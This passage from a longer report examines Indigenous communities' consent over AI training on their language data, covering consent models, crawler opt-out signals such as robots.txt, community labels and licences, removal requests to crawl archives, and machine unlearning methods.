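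People also need to know how well the technology works now. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, writing with Pine, warn that companies may demonstrate their tools in English when almost no AI technology can reach that quality in any Indigenous language. They believe AI was used to translate garbled information that US federal emergency services sent out in Alaska Native languages. A council that has seen only an English demonstration is not well informed when it decides whether to consent.

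Medical researchers have tried several forms of consent for samples they may want to reuse. Under blanket consent, the donor agrees once to a broad range of future research. It is cheap, and researchers often prefer it. In the Havasupai case, the donors understood what the researchers told them, which was that the project concerned diabetes. The failure therefore seems to lie in what they were told, although *To Share or Not to Share?* cites the case as evidence that some minority groups may not fully understand blanket consent forms. Guidelines written to protect Indigenous communities can have the same weakness. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* assessed 38 sets of guidelines and found that some were vague about reuse and suggested broad consent.

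Tiered consent lets a community permit some uses of its data and refuse others. It might allow a speech recogniser for its own archive, allow university research on request, and refuse commercial products and synthetic voices. This works well if the developer trains a separate model for each permitted use. The tiers are hard to keep separate in a single general-purpose model, because the weights that transcribe an archive can also be a starting point for other tools. A developer can block some of these uses if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

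A community can give consent that expires unless it is renewed. The Turtle Mountain Band of Chippewa's tribal law, *59.05.020 Research Agreements*, limits the review board's approval to the period set in the research agreement. A researcher who needs more time must report on the project and request an extension in writing, and the board must also approve changes to the protocol. For an AI model, asking again at each new training run, release or type of product would make more sense than asking once a year. The NIH rule already works a little like this, because researchers can keep a model for longer only by renewing their project. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, renewal no longer gives the community real power.

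The best arrangement is probably for the community to use tiers to decide which training runs may include its data, and for the developer to return for permission before each release. A developer who is unwilling to return is in effect asking for blanket consent, and the community should judge the request on that basis.

### Who can say yes

Harding and colleagues say that only a tribal government can speak for a tribe as a whole, but that other people may have authority over cultural or traditional matters, and that each tribe makes decisions differently. An elected council's signature might be enough for a set of radio broadcasts but not for a ceremonial song. Researchers have to find out how a tribe makes decisions before they ask for its consent.

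They also need the individual's consent, which Harding and colleagues consider equally essential. When the community and the individual permit different uses, the safest rule is to do only what both allow. For the Havasupai samples, that would have meant only diabetes research, whatever else the form said.

If a speaker agrees and the council refuses, whose decision should prevail depends partly on what the recording contains. A council has a strong claim over a sacred story or a healer's knowledge of plants. It has a weaker claim over someone's account of their own childhood, and it should have no power to suppress a speech criticising the council.

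Members of a people will also disagree with each other. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for data that affect many people at once. Randomly selected members of the affected population would hear from different stakeholders, deliberate, and decide for everyone whether to consent and on what conditions. One of the paper's two scenarios concerns training generative AI. The proposal is an untried speculative design for internet users in general. A tribal council could use such an assembly to find out what the tribe's members think, including those who rarely attend meetings. If a company picked the assembly's members instead, it would bypass the people's own institutions.

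Consent is hardest to settle when several nations share a language. Three federally recognised tribes share Cherokee: the Cherokee Nation and the United Keetoowah Band in Oklahoma, and the Eastern Band in North Carolina. Suppose one tribe wants to contribute recordings to an openly released speech recognition model and another objects. Each can decide about its own recordings, but a model trained on Oklahoma speech would also work, perhaps less well, on North Carolina speech, so the first tribe to sign would partly decide for the others. However, if each tribe had a veto, one could stop another from making a reading tool for its own schools.

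A workable compromise would let each nation use its own recordings for tools it controls, but require joint approval before anyone releases model weights or synthetic voices to the public. The three Cherokee tribes already have a joint council, which declared a state of emergency for the language in 2019. Many shared languages have no such body, and a developer's choice of a cooperative partner does not replace one. Pine and the two organisations advise companies not to release models openly without clear consent from a community language authority, but their advice does not cover languages with several authorities.

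### What happens when everyone must agree

Suppose a developer wants to build a corpus from 20 communities and will go ahead only if all of them consent. If each community is 90% likely to agree and they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the project will probably not go ahead.

| Number of communities | Chance that all agree, if each is 90% likely to | Chance that all agree, if each is 99% likely to |
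|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

If the developer instead keeps each community's data separate and trains on whatever it has permission to use, it can expect data from 18 of the 20 communities. The chance of getting data from at least 16 is about 96%.

Real communities hear about each other's experiences, so their decisions are not independent. One Algonquian language group declined a respectful request largely because another team had ignored its refusal. If all 20 communities always made the same decision, they would all consent 90% of the time, and there would be little reason to divide the corpus. In practice, the chance that all of them consent would usually fall between the figure for independent decisions and 90%.

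Dividing the corpus into separate subsets also makes consent freer, because one community can refuse while the rest continue. In an all-or-nothing project, the last community to decide knows that its refusal would waste the work of the other 19.

The Strong Heart Study, which has followed heart disease among American Indians since 1989, shows that community consent can work. All 13 participating tribes and communities approved the research plan, according to *Tobacco Use and Cardiovascular Disease among American Indians*. In 2016 one community in Arizona withdrew, and the study continued without it. Powers, Sanchez and colleagues (2019) report in *Low-moderate arsenic exposure and respiratory in American Indian communities* that the withdrawal cut the cohort from 4,549 people to 3,516. They gave the remaining Arizona participants extra weight, so that the state still counted for about a third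 of the results. This is a standard way to reduce bias, but it uses the people who stayed to represent those who left. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it made up for one people's refusal by repeating a neighbouring people's data.

Separate subsets let each community decide about its own data, but they don't settle who decides about a shared language. If 20 nations speak the same language and each can veto the release of a model of it, the chance that all of them agree is again 12%. The developer also has to record which data belong to which community before training, because it cannot easily separate them afterwards.

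### Ten questions for technology companies

In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, with Pine, published ten questions for communities to put to technology companies. In shortened form, they are:

1. What do you intend to build, and how do you obtain free, prior and informed consent before you create and publish models of our languages?
2. Where did your training data come from, how do you treat "public domain" material, and do you ask communities as well as copyright holders?
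3. What are your policies on sourcing data and releasing Indigenous language models, given that Meta released speech models without consulting the communities?
4. Do you know the OCAP, FAIR and CARE principles, and how do your policies follow them?
5. How do communities take part in development, and will the relationship last beyond a short project?
6. Do qualified speakers assess your models before release, and how do you verify that they have a mandate to share or check their community's information?
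7. Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks?
8. How do you prevent the release of poor models, and what do you do when a community objects?
9. Do you pay communities adequately and share the benefits fairly?
10. What have you done for Indigenous languages so far, and why are you interested in them?

The sixth question deals most directly with who has the authority to make decisions about a language. A fluent speaker employed by a company can judge whether a translation is correct, but may not have the authority to approve its release.

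A company's answers bind it only if they are in a contract. Several could easily become clauses. The answer to the second question could become a guarantee about the sources of the data, the sixth a test by speakers whom the community appoints, and the eighth a complaints procedure with a deadline. The questions are less useful to a community that no company has approached, because a developer who scrapes a website never has to answer them.

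The accompanying advice to companies is stricter than the questions. It calls for community collaborators to own the data and models entirely, and for consent to continue throughout a project. A company could accept these terms for a small model of one language, but hardly for a general-purpose model trained on thousands of other sources. A community that follows the advice will therefore mostly work on dedicated models.

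### Cost and gatekeepers

Critics argue that permission requirements would put companies at a disadvantage because, as *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) explains, companies in countries with looser intellectual property laws could train on far more data. This objection is serious if permission is required for everything on the web, but weaker for Indigenous data, which make up a tiny part of most collections. Leaving the Māori recordings out of Whisper's training data would probably have made little difference to its English, though it would have made its Māori worse.

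Negotiation takes a long time. Credo and Ingram describe how Credo, a Navajo scientist, emailed the administrator of one small tribe for months and met with them three times before the proposal reached the tribal council. There are 575 federally recognised tribes in the United States, and the Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* notes that they may have as many different approaches to AI. If each agreement took one person half a year, the developer would need nearly 290 years of staff time for the United States alone, which a leading AI company could afford but a university department could not.

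Shared templates would reduce the work. The Yurok Tribe lets others adapt its agreement if they credit the tribe, and NC State (2026) announced guidance from university and tribal researchers on choosing the right type of agreement. Requests also create work for communities, though, and a small language office could spend all its time answering developers.

Funders have overestimated the difficulty of obtaining collective consent before. *Initiating Research in Indian Country* (Howard, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that senior staff at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute were sceptical of the Strong Heart Study, partly because of tribal sovereignty. More than 35 years after the study began, tribal partners still review requests for its data before any data are released, according to *Vitamin D Deficiency and Cardiovascular Disease Risk Factors Among American Indian Adolescents*.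 It is clearly feasible to obtain consent from a dozen nations, but not from 5,000 peoples before the next crawl. A developer that wants collective consent therefore has to choose its sources first instead of collecting everything and sorting it later.

The other objection is that collective consent empowers gatekeepers. A council could block a teacher it dislikes, favour its allies or refuse to release material that embarrasses it. It may also know little about what many of its members want. The Native Nations Institute's *Native Nation Rebuilding for Tribal Research and Data Governance* describes tribal authority over research as covering tribal lands and the citizens who live on them. But *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (Gupta, Stephenson and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of Indigenous people live in urban areas.

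A people can guard against abuse by limiting the council's power to material that is truly collective, giving members in cities a vote, and setting deadlines for decisions. The Yurok agreement requires the tribe to answer a request to disclose data by approving it or clearly setting out an alternative. These measures would not stop every abuse, but dropping collective consent would only shift the decision to the developer or to whoever first put the recording online, neither of whom the people's members can vote out.

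A company's lawyers may not accept that a tribe without federal recognition has a government. Gupta and colleagues describe recognition as a flawed process through which the state controls who counts as legitimately Indigenous. A developer who accepts signatures only from recognised tribes would let the US government decide which peoples can refuse consent.

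## Labels, licences and crawler signals

People who copy data from the web usually haven't signed a research agreement that would bind them, so site owners and communities have tried to attach conditions to the data through a file for crawlers, a label in a catalogue or a licence. These conditions help only if they are still attached when someone trains a model and that person has some reason to obey them.

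### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest of these signals is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. A crawler should read it before fetching anything else and skip the pages the owner has ruled out. Owners can address crawlers by name, and two lines are enough to exclude OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, from a whole site (Rijo, *Explaining robots.txt*, 2026). But owners cannot use the file to set conditions on what happens to pages after they are copied.

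Crawlers do not have to obey robots.txt. Martijn Koster proposed the file in 1994, after robots had overwhelmed web servers, and his original text described it as "not enforced by anybody". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022 but left compliance voluntary. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025), a federal judge in New York held that robots.txt is not an access control under US copyright law, because it is only a request that crawlers stay out.

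Refusals are also easy to lose. Each subdomain needs its own file, so an archive that moves its recordings to a new address has to move its refusal too. Crawlers treat a missing file as permission to fetch everything. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that redirects between pages can cancel a preference. Most importantly, the file stays on the website, so the refusal does not go with a recording that someone reposts elsewhere or puts in a dataset.

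Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how well crawlers comply with robots.txt. They gave one busy university website three increasingly strict versions of the file, each for two weeks. The strictest barred most crawlers from every page, so a compliant crawler would request only robots.txt. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot did so. Only 3% of requests from ByteDance's Bytespider and 4% of those from Applebot complied, although Apple promises to respect the file. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use to avoid identifying themselves, complied 1% of the time.

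Some of the crawlers that ignored robots.txt may have been using another crawler's name, and results from one website cannot give precise rates for the whole web. But they suggest that robots.txt works against some large companies' training crawlers and hardly at all against anonymous ones. It may also work less well for partial refusals, which a language project would need if it wanted to open its lessons and close its archive. When the file left one section of the site open, ClaudeBot still complied fully, but only 31% of GPTBot's requests did.

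TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, counted 30% of AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 as bypassing robots.txt, according to Digiday. These include visits that have nothing to do with training. ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, bypassed the file most often. TollBit counts such visits as bypasses, but according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to them because a person started them. Anthropic says all its bots obey the file.

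In 2026 TollBit found that bots ignored the median European site's refusals nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Its cofounder, Olivia Joslin, speculated to Digiday that this might be partly because Europe has more languages and developers want material in many of them. If she is right, sites in Indigenous languages are likely to get more unwanted visits, because they hold text and speech that developers can hardly find anywhere else.

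### Whose refusal a signal records

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Often the site's owner had not made the decision. Shoptet, an online shop platform, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs because it had recently begun to refuse AI training on its customers' behalf unless they changed the setting. On platforms that opt out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on.

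Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". It could help a small language project, whose web host might protect it before anyone there had heard of robots.txt. But it also means that a developer learns very little from the absence of a refusal, since a volunteer-run dictionary may have nobody who knows how to write one. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample contained only general rules for all crawlers, and Lawenda found that popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others.

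Even a deliberate signal comes from whoever runs the site, who may not be the community. A teacher who posts lessons on a video platform, for instance, cannot edit the platform's crawler rules. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) illustrates how concentrated this control is with a scraped collection of images and captions, in which the 50 largest domains supplied 11.6 million items. Those domains' settings determined whether a crawler could enter, regardless of what the people who made the pictures wanted.

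### The IETF's new preference signals

An IETF working group is trying to standardise more specific signals. The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses of a file: training a generative AI model, giving the file to such a model as input, and search. A site can allow or disallow each use, and its preference counts as unknown for any use it does not mention. For example, the line "train-ai=n, search=y" would refuse training and permit search.

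If several statements conflict, the most restrictive applies. This would suit communities, since a people's refusal would override a museum's permission if both were attached to the same recording. But a people would have difficulty attaching its refusal to a recording on someone else's server. The companion draft by Illyes and Thomson (2026), *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, puts preferences in robots.txt or in the information a server sends with a page, and whoever runs the server controls both. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

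The definitions also leave gaps. The draft defines a generative model as one that generates synthetic content. A model that produces synthetic speech clearly qualifies, but a speech recogniser such as Whisper only transcribes what somebody said, so a community's refusal of training might not cover it. Permission for search includes permission to train models used only for search, even if the owner has refused AI training.

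One disputed clause would require developers who comply with training preferences to pass those preferences on when they distribute the trained model. No other signal would carry over to the trained model. The group has not decided whether to keep the clause. Progress has been slow in general. Minutes of the IETF meeting in March 2026 record that the group had removed many contentious terms, and both drafts were still unfinished after the August 2026 target listed in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Developers would be free to ignore the preferences even if the standard were finished.

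### Labels that communities write

Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels let a community attach its own statements to material that others hold. They come from Local Contexts, an organisation that Jane Anderson of New York University co-founded after seeing how the law had made outsiders "the owners of Indigenous culture", as Anderson told the University of Arizona for *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025). A community chooses from a set of labels, adapts the wording and asks whoever holds the material to display them. Biocultural Labels work the same way for biological samples, genetic data and environmental information. Museums and researchers cannot apply labels themselves, but they can post a Notice to tell visitors that Indigenous rights may apply and that the institution is willing to work with the community.

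Labels can express much more than a crawler rule can. A community can use them to ask people to listen to a song only in a certain season, reserve it for women or men, or state that the community has checked the catalogue entry. The Library of Congress displays three labels with the Passamaquoddy cylinder recordings. In them, the tribe asks for correct credit, offers the recordings for education and refuses commercial use. The labels are in Passamaquoddy and English.

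The labels have no legal force and rely on readers to respect them, although an archive can make following them a condition of access. They are also written for human readers. A developer who builds a speech dataset keeps the audio and transcripts but discards the catalogue page, including the label. If a text crawler does collect the label's wording, the model learns to predict it like any other sentence on the page, not to follow it. A non-commercial label also doesn't settle whether a university may train a model and publish the weights, so communities worried about training should mention it explicitly.

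A label can stay with data only if datasets have a place to record it. IEEE 2890-2025, *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*, is meant to provide one. The IEEE, a large engineering association, approved the document on 10 September 2025 and published it on 14 November. The standard sets out what a record of origin should contain, when and where to disclose it, and how to embed it digitally so that it can move between databases. According to the IEEE abstract, its purposes include connecting data to people and place and, when appropriate, making later benefit-sharing easier.

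The practice covers old collections as well as new data. Its "data actors" include devices, applications and organisations, but it holds people responsible for what machines do. A developer who followed it could find every recording from a given people and ask about each one. But it is a recommended practice, so developers can ignore it unless a funder, contract or law requires it. Stephanie Russo Carroll, a Dene/Ahtna scholar who chaired the working group, calls provenance "the first step" towards letting Indigenous peoples govern how others use and share their data.

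### Te Hiku Media's licence and its alternatives

A licence goes further than a label because it sets conditions on permission. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind Papa Reo, has written a set of Kaitiakitanga licences named after the Māori concept of guardianship. One of them, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, covers Kaituhi, the broadcaster's transcription tool.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the software behind its transcription tool Kaituhi, grants access only to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku Media is the guardian of the tool, and users keep guardianship of the recordings they upload. An iwi that transcribes its own interviews can therefore share them within its organisation as its customs allow. Contributors can choose whether to let Te Hiku Media use their data to improve the service. Under the terms for Rongo,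 another of its tools, Te Hiku Media instead becomes guardian of the data that people share with it.

The strictest term in the Kaituhi licence forbids using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this term, a company could use Kaituhi to transcribe thousands of hours of Māori radio, then train a rival speech recogniser on the matched audio and text, benefiting from Te Hiku's work without asking for the recordings behind it. AI companies set similar terms to protect themselves. OpenAI, for example, has long forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models.

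Te Hiku says it does not use an open licence because most Māori lack the resources to profit from public goods, so open access would mainly help outsiders. Under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), for example, anyone may copy, adapt and sell the material if they give credit, and the licensor cannot revoke the permission. A village school receives the same rights as a company with a data centre, but only the company can train a large model.

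Two African licences are meant to correct this imbalance while keeping data fairly open. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which legal scholars at the University of Pretoria helped to develop, gives users in Africa and other developing countries easier terms, while users elsewhere are expected to share benefits. The Esethu licence, written for a collection of isiXhosa speech in South Africa, also favours African users and charges outside companies, with the money going towards more data. Both licences permit training and distinguish users mainly by location. Te Hiku instead considers what users intend, which gives the guardian more control but makes it harder for prospective users to know in advance whether a use is allowed. Te Hiku also forbids others to adopt its licence text without approval.

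### Can a licence bind someone who never agreed?

If somebody owns copyright in recordings on a site with a Kaitiakitanga licence, someone who scrapes them without reading the licence may still infringe that copyright. A copyright licence is a permission, and copying outside its terms is copying without permission. But a licence that relies on copyright also has copyright's limits. The conditions of Creative Commons licences, for example, do not restrict uses that the law already allows, such as fair use.

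Without copyright, the licence can work only as a contract, which requires agreement. Someone who creates an account and accepts the terms has agreed, but someone who visits an open page with a link to the terms may not have. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a US appeals court held a company to a website's terms because it had returned every day knowing the terms. Scrapers have done better in recent cases. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge found that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* the same year, another judge held that federal copyright law overrode X's terms against copying public posts.

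Te Hiku's licence could therefore probably bind a company that signed up for Kaituhi and used it to build a dataset. It could not bind OpenAI over Māori recordings collected from other websites. If the company that signed up passed its dataset to another company, Te Hiku might have a contract claim only against the first. Te Hiku also describes the text as a living licence that it will keep revising, so the parties might dispute which version the user had accepted.

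A licence is useful even when it cannot be enforced against everyone. Companies that want to behave well learn what the guardian permits, and the others can no longer claim they did not know its terms, a point that was decisive in *Register.com*. The Algonquian dictionaries' blanket notice against scraping may be useful for the same reason.

### Logins, enclaves and their price

Access control is the only one of these tools that can block a crawler. A login keeps out visitors without an account and, unlike an open page, binds users to a contract when they accept its terms. Mukurtu, archive software that grew out of work with the Warumungu people in central Australia, enforces much of what communities can only request with a TK Label. For example, a community can show an item only to women or to members of certain families.

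For research, a community can use an enclave, a secure system where approved researchers analyse data without taking a copy. Staff check the results before releasing them. This check works well for a table of averages but not for a trained model, which is much harder to check. It is safer to keep the model in the enclave too and let outsiders send it requests, much as Te Hiku does with its speech tools.

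Sites that stay open can try to detect bots, but the usual methods have weaknesses. Kim and colleagues explain that AI can now solve the puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human, and that bots can change their internet addresses when a site blocks them. Some sites use traps that feed scrapers endless fake pages. Few sites have strong defences. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all of them in, as Rijo reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026). A small language office is unlikely to do better without help from its web host.

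These barriers also stop people. Someone who lives far from home and half remembers a word their grandmother used may look it up if the dictionary is open, but give up if they have to apply for an account and wait for approval. They may never find the dictionary, because search engines cannot list pages behind a login.

Learners lose much less when a site refuses AI crawlers but leaves its pages open. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, says small sites must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. But AI services send few visitors in return. According to TollBit, AI apps accounted for 0.05% of external referrals to European sites in the first half of 2026. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did, although the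 two groups of searches may have differed in other ways.

A community can also take advantage of the fact that learners look up a few words at a time, while developers want thousands of sentences with their translations. It could leave individual entries open but limit how many pages each visitor can load in an hour, which would barely affect learners. Such a limit would have slowed the students who extracted the Algonquian example sentences, though a patient team could spread its requests over weeks or many addresses. Long recordings with matching transcripts are more valuable for training and fewer beginners need them, so requiring a login for them does less harm. Songs that are reserved by custom for certain people should stay off the open web, since a crawler can copy them in a single visit.

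## Withdrawing data before and after training

Once a crawler has copied a page, changes to the website no longer affect the copy. A community that never agreed to the copying, or that agreed and has changed its mind, has to ask whoever holds copies to delete them. The Algonquian dictionary's editors could send their deletion demand to a single university team, but a community whose recordings ended up in a general web crawl may have to deal with the crawl's archive, the compilers of datasets made from it, several AI companies and thousands of people who have downloaded a model.

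| Where the material is | What the holder can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The source website | The page, at any time | All earlier copies |
| A crawl archive | The page from later crawls and from the search index | Often the stored files, and any copies others have downloaded |
| A dataset made from the archive | The item, in a new version of the dataset | Old versions on other people's computers |
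| A trained model | The item's influence, by retraining without it | An unknown part of that influence, if the developer uses a cheaper method |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing, unless everyone with a copy cooperates | The whole model |
| A model trained on another model's output | That output, by retraining without it | Whatever the new model has already learned from it |

### Crawl archives and the datasets made from them

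Common Crawl, a US non-profit, has copied several billion web pages a month since 2007 and offers the archive for free. Filtered text from the archive made up 60% of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*. A site can block the organisation's crawler, but anyone can still download the pages it collected earlier.

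Common Crawl accepts removal requests, but its executive director, Skrenta (2025), explains in *Setting the Record Straight* that it cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. After a successful request, a community could therefore search for its site and find nothing, even though its pages were still in the files. Skrenta says the search tools were never meant to confirm removal.

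The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November a Times spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. Two years later The Atlantic found many Times articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Skrenta denied misleading publishers and said nobody at Common Crawl had ever claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl delete its members' material. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that the trade body's lawyers were also examining whether Common Crawl's statements about removal had been inaccurate. A language office with one part-time employee has little chance of checking whether its data has been removed if a large newspaper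 could be wrong about this for two years.

Size and organisation seem to help in getting data removed. In November 2025, the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN reported that Common Crawl was removing more than two million news articles at the group's request, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. Small language projects might have more success if a national Indigenous data network made requests for many of them at once.

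In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of every legal opt-out request it had received, because many users of its data did not know about the requests. Developers who want to honor them can now use the list to filter old copies of the archive. But the list records websites, so it is of little use to a people whose songs are on a museum's site.

Companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have trained models on Common Crawl's archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Other groups have filtered the archive into their own datasets, such as DCLM, a collection of web text. A dataset's compiler can publish a new version without a community's pages but cannot recall copies of the old one. Reddit restricted access to its posts in 2023, but in *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025)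 could still train part of an experimental language model on Reddit posts that another project had released.

### How a dataset host could handle a request

*A Framework for Ethical Data Removal from Language Resources* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez et al., 2025) is meant to help hosts decide when to remove data, and it sets out a process for people who want their data removed. Two of its four authors work at Common Crawl, and its example is communities whose languages have little data online. Communities as well as individuals can use the process, so it goes further than a copyright takedown, which only the rights holder or their agent can request.

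A host that accepts withdrawal requests from communities has to work out who speaks for them. Anyone can send an email in a people's name, and one faction could try to remove a dictionary that the rest of the community uses. But if the host demanded proof of copyright or state recognition, it would turn away many of the communities that most need the process. It could reasonably ask which body made the decision and whether other bodies share authority over the material, and it could accept a letter from a language authority or council as evidence.

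Withdrawing data also harms people who did nothing wrong. Removing a large share of the text in a small language makes the next model worse at that language, including for speakers who wanted the model. Researchers can no longer repeat experiments on the original data. These harms are a reason to check a request carefully, but the host can hide the item while it checks. It can restore the item if the request turns out to be mistaken, but it cannot recall copies that people download if the item stays up.

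Software Heritage, a source code archive based in France, takes this approach with its mirrors, which are full copies run by other institutions. Its *Takedown notices on mirrors* says the archive makes disputed material inaccessible as soon as possible to reduce the time pressure on mirror operators. When it acts on a request, it emails the operators the reason, such as a copyright violation, but keeps the request private. Each operator then decides what to do based on its own circumstances. The archive has not yet built the software to automate this. A dataset host could copy the procedure only if it knew who had downloaded the data, so it would need to register its users.

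BigScience, an international project that trained an open language model, designed a system that would reduce the need to recall data. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, local hosts would hold the data from their region, manage researchers' access for each new project and honour legitimate removal requests. A regional host is more likely than a distant one to know which council to contact. Withdrawal would also take effect at the next project, as long as researchers had not kept copies from the last one.

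Some projects promise contributors more than they can deliver. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) gives people who contribute to its language platform "full revocability rights", but also asks them to consent to open-source distribution. The Lab can delete a recording from its own servers and leave it out of future releases, but it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded. A more accurate consent form would tell contributors that they can withdraw fully until the next public release, and only partly after that.

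### Retraining by parts

Before training, a developer who knows where a community's files are can delete them. After training, the surest way to remove their influence is to retrain the model from scratch without them. The developer can't just subtract the files' contribution, because each adjustment to the weights depends on all the adjustments before it.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives a strict definition of successful unlearning. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. A method unlearns some data if it produces each possible model with exactly the same probability as training without that data would. Retraining from scratch meets this definition but is very expensive for a large model.

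SISA, their method that requires less computation, is short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer divides the training data into equal shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between the models. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving the weights before adding each new slice. When somebody uses the system, it combines the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote. If a contributor withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the contributor's data, starting from the last weights saved before the model trained on that data.

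With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes at most 5% as long as a full retrain, since training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data. The saving shrinks quickly when deletions are scattered. A random deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so 50 random deletions all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The expected number of affected shards is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18.5, and the developer has to redo about 92% of the training. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is less than three times the number of shards, or fewer than 60 requests in this example.

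A developer can plan for a people's withdrawal by keeping their recordings together. If all 50 recordings come from one community and are in the same shard, removing them still takes only 5% of the computation of a full retraining. If they also fill the shard's last slice, the developer can remove them without any retraining by restoring the weights it saved just before adding that slice. But the developer has to know whose recordings they are before training starts, and a crawler does not collect this information.

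Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping people who are likely to withdraw may make predictions less fair. If all the Māori recordings are in one shard, only one of the 20 models is trained on Māori, and the other 19 can outvote it. The developer would need to combine answers differently, for example by sending Māori speech only to the model trained on it.

SISA performed well on easy tasks and poorly on a hard one. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled a few removal requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of pictures, it was only 1.36 times faster, and the right category was among its five best guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. Accuracy fell because each separate model had only a twentieth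 of the data, which gave it too few examples of each category.

Language models are likely to have the same problem, and *CodeUnlearn* (2024) argues that isolated shards cannot capture the complex dependencies in language. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss on images by starting every shard from a base model trained on public data. With ten shards, their system lost less than one percentage point on the five-guess measure for a 100-category task. For Indigenous data, though, this moves the problem to the base model, because SISA can remove only what is in the shards, and scraped material would mostly be in the public data that trained the base.

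### Approximate unlearning

Most current research on machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model. The developer needs a "forget set" of examples to remove and a "retain set" of examples on which the model should keep performing well. A common method looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = λ · L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ)

Each L measures how badly the model predicts the examples in that set, and λ is a number the developer chooses to set how much the retained material matters. Ordinary training reduces prediction errors, but the minus sign makes this procedure increase them on the forget set while keeping them low on everything else.

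The simplest version, gradient ascent, drops the first term and only makes the model worse on the forget set, so it can ruin the model's performance on everything else. Gradient difference uses both terms. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the model with its original version and makes smaller updates as the forgotten text becomes less likely than it originally was, which should limit the damage.

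All three need the forget set itself. A developer that deletes a community's files on the day it receives a complaint won't have the examples it needs to unlearn them later. The community could lend its own copy, but it might not want to give a clean set of recordings to a company it distrusts. An agreement could let the developer keep the files in isolation until unlearning is finished and require it to delete them afterwards.

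*ShadowBench* (2026) tested whether these methods remove what a model has learned about a subject or only its answers to questions that name the subject. The table shows some of its results for two models with eight billion weights each. Lower numbers in the second and third columns mean the model forgot more. Control questions check that the model still works, so a higher score is better.

| Model | Overlap with the forgotten answers | Score on indirect questions | Score on control questions |
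|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before unlearning | 0.311 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3, NPO | 0.112 | 64.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3, before unlearning | 0.288 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3, gradient ascent | 0.099 | 38.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3, NPO | 0.130 | 35.0 | 36.5 |

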